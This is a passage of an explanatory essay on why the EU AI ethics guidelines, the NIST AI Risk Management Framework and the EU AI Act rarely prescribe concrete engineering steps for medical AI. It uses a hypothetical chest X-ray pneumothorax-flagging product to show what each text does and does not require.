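# Why the EU AI Act, the EU ethics guidelines and the NIST AI framework rarely prescribe engineering steps for medical AI

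## The three texts, the route to market and four kinds of rule

Medical AI is software that draws conclusions about patients from data, for example by marking a suspected tumour on a scan or warning that someone on a ward is about to get worse. In the European Union and the United States, most such software counts as a medical device, so its maker has to satisfy device law before selling it. Public bodies have also issued texts on trustworthy AI, meant for AI in any field. Three of them come up often in writing on medical AI: the EU's ethics guidelines of 2019, the AI Risk Management Framework that the US agency NIST published in 2023, and the EU AI Act of 2024.

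Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, suggest that these texts mostly don't tell a team building a medical product what to build, test or measure. In their account, frameworks of this sort name the characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as transparency and robustness, but remain "intentionally sector-agnostic and principle-based rather than prescriptive". They worry that teams therefore arrive at clinical evaluation unprepared, and they propose their own design principles for the work before it. Their examples are the AI Act, the NIST framework and the EU White Paper on AI, a 2020 policy paper that built on the ethics guidelines. They don't cite the guidelines themselves there, so applying the claim to them stretches it slightly.

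### Who issued the texts, and with what force

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) are the oldest of the three texts. They were written by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an outside panel the Commission appointed in 2018. The group published a first draft that December, received more than 500 comments and presented the final version on 8 April 2019. The guidelines set seven requirements for anyone who develops or uses AI. In July 2020 the group added a self-assessment checklist for developers and users. Neither the guidelines nor the checklist is legally binding, and no authority inspects companies that claim to follow the guidelines.

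NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is also voluntary. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US government's agency for measurement and technical standards. Congress directed it, in a 2020 statute on AI, to write the framework, which is meant for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares it with the AI Act and finds that the framework has gained some indirect legal effect. US agencies refer to it, and Colorado's first AI statute let companies invoke it as part of a legal defence, until the state replaced that statute in 2026. NIST is now revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House asked it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Removing them would not change how closely the framework describes development work.

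The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a law that the European Parliament and the Council adopted on 13 June 2024. It directly binds companies in every member state, as well as companies elsewhere that sell into the EU. Most of its duties fall on providers and deployers. Under *Article 3* in the European Commission's edition, a provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and then places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, for money or for free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private use. A company that sells its AI software to hospitals is a provider, and the hospitals that use it are deployers. A hospital that builds an AI tool and uses it on its own patients under its own name is both.

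The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its requirements for medical devices do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, the most heavily regulated class of permitted AI. For AI in medical devices, the duties now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. The EU legislature said it postponed them because the technical standards meant to help providers comply and the national authorities meant to supervise providers were late. A type and model of device that was lawfully on the market before 2 August 2028 may stay there without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly.

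A "sector-agnostic" text covers AI in all fields. Lawyers call such a text horizontal, in contrast to a sectoral law, which covers a single field such as medical devices. The NIST framework fits the label because *Appendix D* lists among its design aims that it should be "universally applicable to any AI technology". The ethics guidelines fit too, since their seven requirements concern "AI systems" without specifying a field.

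The AI Act is a less clear-cut case, because the sector affects whether and how the Act applies but not the wording of its requirements. Its legislators describe its contents as "horizontal rules", and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery together as high-risk. The Act covers medical devices through a list of product laws in its Annex I, and since July 2026 the Commission has had a mandate to limit particular duties where a product law on that list already protects people equally well. But the article on robustness is the same for makers of surgical robots and makers of lifts, and it mentions neither patients nor disease. *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act* (Chakraborty and Setty, 2026) calls the Act *lex generalis*, the general rule, and device law *lex specialis*, the specific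 one.

### How a chest X-ray product reaches the market

Suppose a company is developing software that flags chest X-rays that may show a pneumothorax, a lung that has collapsed because air has entered the space between it and the chest wall. The software moves flagged images to the top of the radiologist's reading list. Hospitals already use software of this kind. A large pneumothorax can kill quickly and a small one is easy to overlook, so the software could help patients, but its errors could harm them.

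Before anyone can answer a legal question about the product, the company has to write down its intended purpose, meaning the use the company declares for it, including the context and conditions of use. The instructions, technical documentation and sales material determine that purpose. If the company writes "Detects pneumothorax" instead of "Flags suspected pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays of adults, so that a radiologist reads them sooner", it is describing a different product that requires more evidence, even if the code is identical.

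The intended purpose determines the risk class. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745, the MDR) sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest risk to highest. Under its Rule 11, software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The chest X-ray software informs a diagnosis, so it is at least class IIa. Whether it belongs in a higher class is arguable. A missed collapsed lung can be fatal, but the company would argue for a lower class because a radiologist still reads every image.

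From class IIa upwards, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a member state, must check the software before sale. The company's own declaration that the software meets the law is not enough. This requirement also makes the product high-risk under the AI Act, which treats an AI system as high-risk when it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside check. Chakraborty and Setty conclude that most AI for diagnosis, monitoring or therapy falls into the high-risk class.

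Device companies must develop their products under a quality management system, a set of written procedures for design, risk management, testing, suppliers, changes and complaints that staff follow and can show they followed. Most companies base theirs on the international standard ISO 13485. Its European version is a harmonised standard, meaning that the Commission requested it from the European standards organisations and then cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Following such a standard is optional, but a company that does so gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

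Alongside this, the company carries out a clinical evaluation, using clinical data to assess whether the device performs as intended in the patients it is for and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. The data can come from published literature, an equivalent device or the company's own study. For the chest X-ray software, the obvious choice is a retrospective study, in which the team runs the software on stored X-rays for which it already knows the right answer and counts the mistakes. Pre-market development covers all this work up to sale, so it is wider than the "pre-clinical" phase of Bakumenko and colleagues, which stops before clinical evaluation.

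The notified body then carries out the conformity assessment, in which it audits the quality system and examines the technical documentation. If satisfied, it issues a certificate. The company signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product. It may then sell the product throughout the EU but must keep monitoring how it performs. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, notified bodies will check compliance with them as part of the same procedure. However, there may not be enough notified bodies ready to do this. The amending regulation lets bodies designated under device law assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026, under certain conditions. That period would end in January 2028, half a year before the duties for medical devices begin, and by then a notified body would need a designation under the AI Act itself.

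In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the device. For most AI products, the company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, a procedure known as 510(k). A novel device of low or moderate risk goes through "De Novo" classification instead, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval.

The two European laws use different words for the same parties. The company is the "manufacturer" under the MDR and the "provider" under the AI Act. The radiologist who sees the flag is a "user" under the MDR. The "deployer" under the AI Act will usually be the hospital, since the term covers whole organisations. Chakraborty and Setty warn against treating "user" and "deployer" as synonyms.

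### Four kinds of rule

It is hard to settle whether a text is "prescriptive" when the word covers everything from "be careful" to a laboratory protocol. The table therefore separates four kinds of rule and applies each to one aim, robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working when conditions are worse than, or different from, those it was developed for. The sentences in the last column, including the numbers, are invented for the chest X-ray software.

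| Kind of rule | What it fixes | Robustness at this level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principle | An aim | The software should be resilient to poor image quality. |
| Process duty | An activity, with the result left open | The manufacturer shall test the software on poor-quality images and document the results. |
| Performance requirement | A result, with the method left open | On bedside X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data, the software shall flag at least 90% of pneumothoraces. |
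| Technical specification | The method itself | The manufacturer shall run the software on a named reference set of 1,000 X-rays, with and without a stated level of added noise; the share of pneumothoraces it flags shall fall by no more than 3 percentage points. |

An engineering step is an instruction specific enough for a developer to carry out and an outsider to check. Performance requirements and technical specifications qualify, but principles don't, because two teams can do entirely different things and both sincerely claim to have followed the same principle.

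Process duties are hard to classify. A developer can carry out the one in the table, and an auditor can check that a test took place. But the rule gives the auditor no basis for objecting if the team tested only ten images, or tested a thousand and found that the software failed on half of them. It seems right to leave process duties out because they guarantee only a document, though someone who thinks that good procedures reliably produce good products would include them.

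A number alone isn't enough for a performance requirement either. Under the rule "The software shall flag at least 90% of pneumothoraces", a team can reach 90% on large, obvious collapses and fall far short on small ones. The rule can be checked only once it also names the patients and images it applies to, which moves it some way towards a technical specification.

How specific a rule is does not depend on how binding it is. The ethics guidelines state that "AI systems need to be resilient and secure", which is a principle without legal force. *Article 15*, in the European Commission's edition, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". Companies will eventually face penalties for breaching that requirement, but it is still a principle in form because it does not specify how much resilience is enough. The same article also requires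 "technical and organisational measures", which is a loose process duty. A much firmer process duty requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use, but it sets no minimum accuracy. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage others to develop the measurement methods.

Bakumenko and colleagues contrast principle-based texts with prescriptive ones, but much of the AI Act lies between the two. Their claim therefore has two parts. The first is that the three texts contain only principles, which the lines just quoted from Article 15 already make doubtful for the Act. The second is that the texts contain few engineering steps, which could be true even of a law full of binding duties. The second part matters more to a development team.

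### What the team has to decide before sale

The company must make many choices before it can sell its chest X-ray software. Four of them show what an engineering step would have to specify.

The team needs data, so it has to choose which hospitals, X-ray machines and patients its images come from. It also has to decide whether to include bedside X-rays of people too ill to stand, which are harder to read but are where a missed collapse may do most damage. The right answer for each image could come from one radiologist, a panel of three, or a CT scan of the same patient, which is more reliable but exists for only some patients, and the team has to decide which to use. Many patients whose X-rays show a pneumothorax already have a chest drain to treat it, and a model trained on those images can learn to recognise the drain. It would then score well in testing but fail on the untreated patients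 the company built it for.

The team also has to choose error rates. The software gives each image a score, and the team sets the threshold above which it flags an image. If 20 of every 1,000 X-rays show a pneumothorax, one threshold might give a sensitivity of 90% (the share of true cases flagged) and a specificity of 90% (the share of other images not flagged). The software then finds 18 cases, misses 2 and raises 98 false alarms, so only about one flag in six is right. A stricter threshold might give a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, which reduces false alarms to about 29 but raises missed cases to 4. More training or better data can improve both figures, but for any finished model the team has to trade one against the other, and it can't work out by mathematics alone how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one pneumothorax.

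The team would also have to decide whether the screen shows the radiologist a bare flag, a probability, an outline around the suspicious area, or a coloured map of the parts of the image that most influenced the score. A probability of 80% is useful only if about eight in ten images with that score show a pneumothorax, which the team would have to verify. A coloured map may reassure the radiologist even if it doesn't reflect what the model computed. Showing just the flag may be defensible for software that only reorders a reading list.

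The last choice is which records to keep. For each X-ray, the software could store the score, the model version, the time of the flag and, if the hospital's systems can pass it back, the radiologist's conclusion. The company also has to decide how much to record during development about where the images came from, who labelled them and which model versions it rejected. If the software misses a collapsed lung two years after launch, an investigator will want to know which version was running and whether its training images included similar patients. The company can answer only if it decided before the first sale to keep that information.

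## What the EU ethics guidelines and the NIST framework ask of a developer

### How four principles became 63 questions

The expert group that wrote the ethics guidelines drew four principles from fundamental rights in EU law, such as human dignity and non-discrimination. The principles are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group uses "explicability" to mean being open about what a system is for, what it can do and, as far as possible, how it reaches its outputs. Medical schools teach a similar list: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice.

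The group then derived its seven requirements from four principles. Respect for autonomy leads to human agency and oversight, and explicability leads to transparency. Prevention of harm leads to technical robustness and safety, and also to privacy and data governance. Fairness leads to accountability, and also to a single requirement on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. The last requirement, societal and environmental well-being, comes from both fairness and prevention of harm.

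The makers of the chest X-ray software would learn from "prevention of harm" only that they shouldn't hurt patients. The requirement for technical robustness and safety is more specific. According to the European Commission's summary of the guidelines, a system needs a fallback plan in case something goes wrong, and it has to be accurate, reliable and reproducible. This gives the team topics to work on, but no test or number for any of them.

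The guidelines also have a few pages on methods, in which the group recommends testing as early as possible, with several metrics and diverse testers. It also suggests that developers consider "red teams" who deliberately try to break the system. An engineer could start work from this passage but would still have to decide which attacks to try and what the system must survive.

The group deliberately left medical detail out of its guidelines and did not specify who should write it. In the introduction, it noted that a system recommending music doesn't raise the same concerns as one proposing critical medical treatment. It therefore said that developers should adapt the guidelines to each application, and it wanted someone to explore whether individual sectors needed an additional approach. It also warned that even a very detailed ethics code for one domain could not replace ethical reasoning.

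The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that stakeholders welcomed the "practical nature of the guidelines" and their concrete guidance to developers. The guidelines may well have seemed practical to readers who compared them with earlier declarations on AI ethics, many of which only stated principles. A device manufacturer would instead compare them with the standards it is used to, which describe tests.

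The group tried to go further with its assessment list of 2020, usually known as ALTAI. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* presents the final list as "a set of concrete steps for self-assessment" and reports that more than 350 stakeholders helped pilot an earlier version. Amram, Cignoni and colleagues (2022), in *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, counted 63 questions, many with sub-questions. A developer can answer them on paper or in a web tool that charts how well the system meets each requirement and adds recommendations. The chart is based only on the developer's answers. According to the disclaimer in the Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI*, the experts don't guarantee that an assessed system meets the seven requirements.

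ALTAI also leaves sector-specific detail to the organisations that use it. In the introduction to *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self assessment*, the group invites them to "add elements to it as they see fit", with their sector in mind.

### Answering ALTAI for the chest X-ray software

An online reprint of the robustness questions, oddly titled *Human Agency and Oversight*, includes one on whether the developer has set up steps to "monitor, and document the AI system's accuracy". The X-ray company can easily say yes, for example by running the software on 500 stored images every month and filing the results. Under this question, somebody must measure accuracy and record it, but the company still has to choose the images and the measure, and decide how bad a result would stop the release.

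A more demanding question concerns measures to ensure that the data are complete, of high quality and "representative of the environment the system will be deployed in". A company that trained its model only on outpatients who could stand, and now wants to sell to intensive care units, can't honestly answer yes. The question gives little help in less extreme cases. Suppose bedside X-rays make up 8% of the training images but 30% of the images at the hospitals that will buy the software. Two managers could disagree about whether the training data are representative enough, and the list has no rule for deciding between them.

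The group gives its most technical advice on robustness in a footnote, where it notes that accuracy may be the wrong measure for some applications and that developers can also monitor false positives, false negatives and the F1 score. The F1 score is a number between 0 and 1 that combines the share of true cases the software flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

The earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, 20 of them showing a pneumothorax, shows that the warning is sound. Software that never flags anything is right about the 980 images without a pneumothorax, so its accuracy is 98%. The threshold that finds 18 of the 20 cases, with 98 false alarms, has an accuracy of only 90%. A company that looked only at accuracy would therefore prefer the useless product. It could avoid this mistake by also checking F1, which is 0 for software that never flags a case.

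But F1 isn't enough to choose between the two working thresholds. The one that finds 18 cases has an F1 of about 0.26. The stricter one finds 16, raises only 29 false alarms, and has an F1 of about 0.49. The stricter threshold scores clearly better, although it misses 4 patients with a collapsed lung instead of 2. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to those patients and how much time the false alarms take. F1 measures neither, and the footnote has no advice on how to weigh them.

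One of the questions on transparency is "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?" The company could answer yes because the screen shows an outline around the suspicious area or a coloured map, or because the manual has a paragraph on neural networks. A related question is whether the developer continuously surveys users to find out if they understand the decisions. This would at least lead the company to talk to radiologists, but it wouldn't reveal whether the coloured map reflects what the model computed, since radiologists can understand a misleading map.

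The questions on traceability are more specific. The group asks whether the developer can trace which data and which model led to a given recommendation. An outsider could check a "yes" by picking a recommendation from last March and asking which model version produced it. This question comes close to prescribing an engineering step, but the list doesn't specify how long the company must keep the records or how much they must contain.

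### The NIST framework's functions and characteristics

NIST built its framework around activities, which it sorts into four functions. Govern covers the organisation's policies, responsibilities and culture, and applies across the other three. Under Map, the organisation works out what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. Measure covers testing and tracking risks. Under Manage, the organisation decides which risks to treat, whether to go ahead and how to respond when something fails. NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and then 72 subcategories, each describing in a sentence or two something the organisation should have achieved.

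Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI apply across the functions. Dhiman lists them as validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the rest. The list overlaps heavily with the EU's seven requirements, but NIST separates explainability from transparency and has no separate characteristic for human oversight or the environment. NIST also acknowledges that the characteristics can conflict, for instance when a more accurate model is harder to interpret, and leaves the organisation to resolve such conflicts in its own context.

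Dhiman describes the NIST framework as "outcome-based rather than prescriptive". An outcome in the framework is usually a state of the organisation, not a performance level, as a device engineer might assume. For example, an organisation fulfils one Map subcategory once it has determined and documented its risk tolerances.

NIST does not make that decision itself. Its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, because tolerable risk depends heavily on the application and on law, policy and industry norms, and changes over time. NIST says organisations should use their sector's established guidelines where these exist and otherwise define a reasonable tolerance themselves. It adds that if a system presents unacceptable risks, such as imminent severe harm, development and deployment should stop until those risks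 are under control.

The X-ray company could therefore follow the framework equally well with either of its two thresholds. NIST's reasoning is fair for an agency writing for every industry, since the error rate a music service can tolerate is irrelevant to detecting a collapsed lung. But someone else then has to set the tolerable rate for a collapsed lung, and the framework doesn't name anyone to do it.

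### Two subcategories, followed down to the Playbook

NIST suggests actions for each subcategory in the Playbook, a companion website. The Playbook is the most detailed layer of the framework, but NIST says it is neither a checklist nor a set of steps to follow in its entirety.

Under subcategory Measure 2.5, the organisation should demonstrate that the system it is about to deploy is valid and reliable, and document how far its results hold beyond the conditions in which it was developed. The definition of "valid" comes from an ISO standard and requires objective evidence that the system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use, but those requirements have to come from elsewhere.

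In the Playbook, NIST suggests defining the operating conditions under which the system will be validated, testing it in scenarios that differ from those conditions, and logging attempts to use it outside its valid range. NIST distinguishes several forms of validity, including external validity, meaning that results generalise beyond the training conditions. Its most specific suggestion is to assess how much the system's results vary, using standard methods such as confidence intervals, bootstrapping (recomputing a result on many random resamples of the test data) and cross-validation (training and testing repeatedly on different splits of the data).

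This is sound statistical advice, and it would improve a careless team's work. Suppose the X-ray company tests its software on 100 images that show a pneumothorax, and the software flags 90. The sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 83% to 94%. With 1,000 such images and 900 flags, the interval narrows to between 88% and 92%. The company now knows how uncertain its figure is, but not whether a true sensitivity of 83% would be acceptable. Until it decides that, it can't work out how many images it should have collected.

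Under Measure 2.9, the organisation should explain, validate and document the model, and interpret its output in context, so that people can use it responsibly. The Playbook's guidance here is quite technical. NIST suggests using inherently explainable models where possible, such as decision trees and generalised additive models (which add up separate contributions from each input). It also recommends documenting the model type, training data, evaluation data and decision thresholds. Since explanations may not accurately summarise a complex system, developers should test them for properties such as fidelity, meaning how closely the explanation matches what the model does, and try them out on end users before deployment.

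That last suggestion can reveal a problem that ALTAI's transparency questions don't cover. A team that tested the fidelity of its coloured map might find that the map barely changes when the model's score does. But NIST doesn't specify which fidelity test to run or set a minimum result, and different tests can rank the same explanations differently. The advice on explainable models also fits the X-ray product badly, because decision trees work well on tables of patient data but poorly on raw images.

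Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, proposes to close this kind of gap with automatic gates, which a model could pass at each stage of development only by meeting measurable thresholds. Catapang works mainly with language models and hasn't yet tested whether the gates improve anything. Still, a Playbook action needs the two things these gates would add, a threshold and a consequence for missing it.

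NIST planned for more specific content in profiles, which apply the framework to a particular setting. Its examples of possible profiles are hiring and fair housing. Its Generative AI Profile of July 2024 identifies twelve areas of risk and proposes more than two hundred actions, but it covers generative AI across all sectors, and most of it has little to do with software that sorts X-rays. A profile for health care could name patient groups, reference methods and error measures, but NIST does not appear to have issued one. It also seems not to have replaced version 1.0 of the framework, since in mid-2026 Dhiman still described the revision as ongoing.

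The table sorts the contents of both texts by the four kinds of rule. Both texts are voluntary, so "process duty" here means only that the text describes an activity as a binding rule would.

| Part of the text | Kind of rule | What the X-ray team gets from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU: four principles and seven requirements | Principle | The software should be accurate and reliable. |
| EU: ALTAI | Mostly process duties, phrased as questions | Monitor accuracy and document it. |
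| NIST: seven characteristics | Principle | The software should be valid and explainable. |
| NIST: subcategories | Mostly process duties | Demonstrate validity; document the limits. |
| NIST: Playbook | Process duties with optional methods | Consider confidence intervals; test explanations for fidelity. |

The guidelines say that people should be told when they are dealing with an AI system, which a developer can do and an outsider can check. Traceability in ALTAI comes close to being a requirement of this kind, as shown above. Otherwise, neither text contains a performance requirement or a technical specification for this product. Bakumenko and colleagues are therefore wrong if they mean that such frameworks consist only of principles, but they are largely right that a team can't take its tests from them.

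### What medical teams found when they used the guidelines

Amram and colleagues, a group of lawyers, engineers and computer scientists, worked through ALTAI for a tool that would analyse images of skin to help detect melanoma early. They found that yes/no answers weren't enough, because the developer has to justify choosing one safeguard over another. Some questions depended on terms that the list leaves the reader to define, such as "an adequate working definition of fairness". Their solution was to set up a board of doctors, engineers, data protection specialists and ethicists to interpret the questions, possibly with an independent adviser. ALTAI got these people talking about the right subjects, but the board would have had to supply the specifications.

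A European project on Parkinson's disease shows how much room developers can have to interpret the EU guidelines. Saad, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be*, asked the project's ten developers and data scientists to rate how important each ALTAI topic was to their work on a ten-point scale. Accuracy, privacy and reliability were among the highest-rated topics, which scored between 7.1 and 8.4. General safety, risk management and traceability scored between 5.0 and 5.8, and effects on society and democracy scored 4.7. The project set environmental well-being aside as unrelated to its work.

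Those middling scores are lower than they look, because the researchers converted a three-point scale by multiplying by 10/3. The lowest possible score was therefore 3.3, and a 5 means that the average answer was halfway between "low" and "medium". The scores may have an innocent explanation; perhaps colleagues elsewhere in the project were handling safety. Saad and colleagues stress that this was an internal exercise with ten people, not a test of ALTAI. They also credit the list with helping the project to place safeguards, such as adversarial testing, at particular stages of development. Still, a medical team would find nothing in a list written for all sectors to show that safety must be a high priority.

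Three health pilots in the European project SHAPES used the web tool. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*, the project's report on its lessons, says the tool was easy to use but its recommendations were long and hard to understand and apply. The researchers therefore wrote and validated their own list. The pilots scored highest on transparency and lowest on technical robustness and safety. These scores come from self-assessment, so they may reflect which questions are easier to answer yes to.

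*Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes a case much like the chest X-ray software. The team showed radiologists and other specialists a model's prediction for an X-ray with an image explaining it, and asked them to rate how much they trusted the two together. The team judged that the interface met ALTAI's requirement on human agency and oversight because it made clear that an AI model was at work. But the specialists did not fully trust the model, so the team returned to the first phase of development to make it more reliable. The team had found the problem using a measure of trust that was not part of ALTAI, which combined the specialists' ratings with the model's accuracy.

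Researchers also lack measures for checking finished products against the guidelines. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* examined the public documentation of 14 radiology products already certified in the EU, using a 55-question survey that the researchers had to design themselves. For the median product, the documentation contained 29.1% of the information the survey asked for. The low figure isn't evidence that the companies skipped the work, because a notified body sees far more than the public does.

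Z-Inspection is a more demanding approach in which a team of outside specialists, including doctors, engineers, lawyers and ethicists, examines a single system in its setting. They discuss specific scenarios of use, describe the problems in their own words, and only then match each problem to the principles and requirements of the EU guidelines.

Its best-known medical case is a tool in Copenhagen that listened to emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a possible cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, the model had recognised 84% of cardiac arrests and the dispatchers 73%. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who saw the model's alerts recognised 93% of the arrests it had detected, and dispatchers who didn't see them recognised 91%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

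In *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, Zicari and colleagues (2021) report the Z-Inspection team's finding that nobody had firmly settled how many false alarms were acceptable for each additional cardiac arrest recognised. Dispatchers couldn't see why the tool had raised an alert, so they had little information to help them when they disagreed with it. The team also suspected that the training calls didn't cover enough languages and accents, and that the tool might therefore work less well for some callers. It noted that no formal ethical assessment had taken place.

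A developer could act on every one of these findings. They came from people who understood emergency calls, statistics and the tool itself, and the seven requirements served mainly as headings for sorting them. Writing for the Z-Inspection initiative, Brodersen, Caggiano and colleagues (2025) make much the same point in general terms in *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare*, arguing that trustworthiness may remain rhetoric unless values become procedures, documentation requirements and quality metrics "within the specific domain". They think assessments like theirs improve systems, but concede that there is little evidence so far on long-term performance or public trust in clinical use.

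### Mittelstadt's argument, and whether it reaches medical AI

Medicine also relies on thin principles. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt offered an explanation for why they work there. He observed that AI ethics was settling on principles that closely resemble those of medical ethics, and that the EU expert group's principles were an example. He argued that principles guide doctors because medicine supports them with four things that AI development lacks. The chest X-ray company is a good test of this argument because it develops AI and sells it for medical use.

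Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to put the patient's interests before their own. AI developers mostly work for companies and answer to employers and shareholders. Device law reduces this difference for the X-ray company by requiring it to show that the benefits to patients outweigh the risks. But the company doesn't owe any particular patient the loyalty that the radiologist does. If a lower threshold would save lives but annoy the hospitals that buy the software, the company has a conflict of interest that a doctor is not supposed to have.

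Medicine also has a long professional history, with oaths, codes and a developed idea of what a good doctor does. Mittelstadt found nothing comparable among AI developers, who come from many disciplines and have no single profession. The X-ray company probably employs some people who began their careers under device regulation and others who came from general software a year ago. How much of the older device culture the newcomers absorb must vary by company, so Mittelstadt's argument seems to hold for some firms and not others.

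His remaining two conditions are real accountability and proven methods for turning principles into practice. In medicine, hospitals have ethics committees, professional societies publish guidance, and decades of cases show what respect for autonomy requires at the bedside. A doctor who ignores all this can face a malpractice suit or lose the licence to practise. Medical AI has some proven methods. Researchers have long known how to measure the accuracy of a diagnostic test, and the X-ray company can use their study designs. But no comparably established method exists for showing that an explanation on a screen helps a radiologist catch the software's mistakes. The company is more accountable than most AI developers, since authorities can take its product off the market, but no professional board can bar the engineer who chose the training data from practising.

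The philosopher Carissa Véliz, who also wrote about the comparison in 2019, drew a more hopeful lesson from medicine. She argued that ethical codes, ethics committees and respect for autonomy were key to the development of medical ethics, and that digital ethics should copy them. On this view, what Mittelstadt describes is a stage of development, and medical AI could pass through it faster than the rest of the field because hospitals already have ethics committees. Mittelstadt could accept most of this, since he claimed that principles don't work without institutions, and Véliz recommends institutions of that kind.

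Elizabeth Seger, replying in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022), grants that high-level principles are a poor starting point for deriving design rules. She suggests that their main value lies in influencing the culture of the people who build AI, who come to regard certain questions as part of their job. The melanoma board fits her account quite well. Her account could also be true of the X-ray company and still be of little use when somebody has to fix the threshold.

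Part of Mittelstadt's argument therefore does not apply to medical AI where medicine or device law already provides methods or rules. Developers can draw on a century of research into diagnostic tests to apply a principle such as "be accurate", but they have much less research to help them apply "be explainable". Mittelstadt's proposals included licensing the developers of high-risk AI, as countries license doctors. European device law instead certifies the product and the company's procedures, and the AI Act attaches its duties to this certification system.

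## What the EU AI Act requires of a medical device

Most of the AI Act's duties on developers apply only to high-risk systems. For medical devices, the test is in Article 6(1), under which a system is high-risk only if it meets two conditions.

### The classification test

The first condition is that the AI must be a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Section A of the annex lists the MDR and the IVDR, the EU regulation on tests of samples such as blood and tissue, so the high-risk duties apply to medical devices directly. Section B lists laws on products such as cars and aircraft, and the duties apply to those products only through their own laws.

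The second condition is that the product needs an outside conformity assessment under its own law before sale.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat an AI system as a product in its own right if the company markets it independently, it has its own intended purpose and a law in Annex I regulates it directly. The chest X-ray software meets these conditions. It also needs assessment by a notified body because it is at least class IIa, so it is high-risk. The company can't avoid this classification by arguing that the software only reorders a reading list and has no safety role, because that argument applies to components and the software is itself the device.

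Now suppose another company sells a class I app that uses AI to estimate a woman's fertile days and help her conceive. The app meets the first condition because it is a device, but it fails the second because the company certifies it without a notified body, so it is not high-risk. The company must still avoid the practices that the Act prohibits for all AI. Few diagnostic apps qualify as class I, because Rule 11 of the MDR puts them in class IIa or higher. Some class I devices are also high-risk. *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) is a set of questions and answers issued jointly by the Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, the groups of national representatives for medical devices and for the AI Act. Its table of device classes lists a class I device with a measuring function as high-risk, because a notified body has to check it.

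A feature inside a larger device is harder to classify. For example, a CT scanner might have an AI feature that learns which screen layout each radiographer prefers. A notified body must assess the scanner, so whether the feature is high-risk depends on whether it is a safety component. The original Act defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property, but it did not define "safety function". In 2026, the European Union's legislature decided that this wording could make too many systems high-risk.

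*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the changes in the text of the Act. Under the new wording, a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety or to property. A new paragraph excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of such things as user assistance, convenience or performance optimisation. Under the next paragraph, this exclusion does not apply to any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

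The screen-layout feature is therefore not a safety component, since its failure would at most inconvenience the radiographer. A feature that adjusts the scanner's radiation dose to produce sharper images would be one, even though its purpose is better performance, because its failure could expose a patient to too much radiation. The European Commission makes a similar distinction for gas boilers. AI that optimises combustion is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, while AI that plans heating times around a family's habits is not. A company can't change a component's classification just by describing its purpose differently, because the classification also depends on what happens when the component fails. The 2026 change should therefore help makers of convenience features but do little for anyone else in medicine.

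Under certain conditions, the MDR lets hospitals build AI for their own patients without a notified body, and the Medical Device Coordination Group concludes that such a system is not high-risk under the AI Act. If a university hospital wrote the chest X-ray software itself and used it only in-house, Articles 9 to 15 would not apply, even though the patients and the possible errors would be the same. The group acknowledges that in-house devices carry risks and has promised further guidance on them.

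The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft for consultation on 19 May and does not appear to have adopted a final version. The draft quotes the definition of a safety component from before the July amendment, although its interpretation of "safety function" is already almost identical to the new law's. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

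### The duties and their open words

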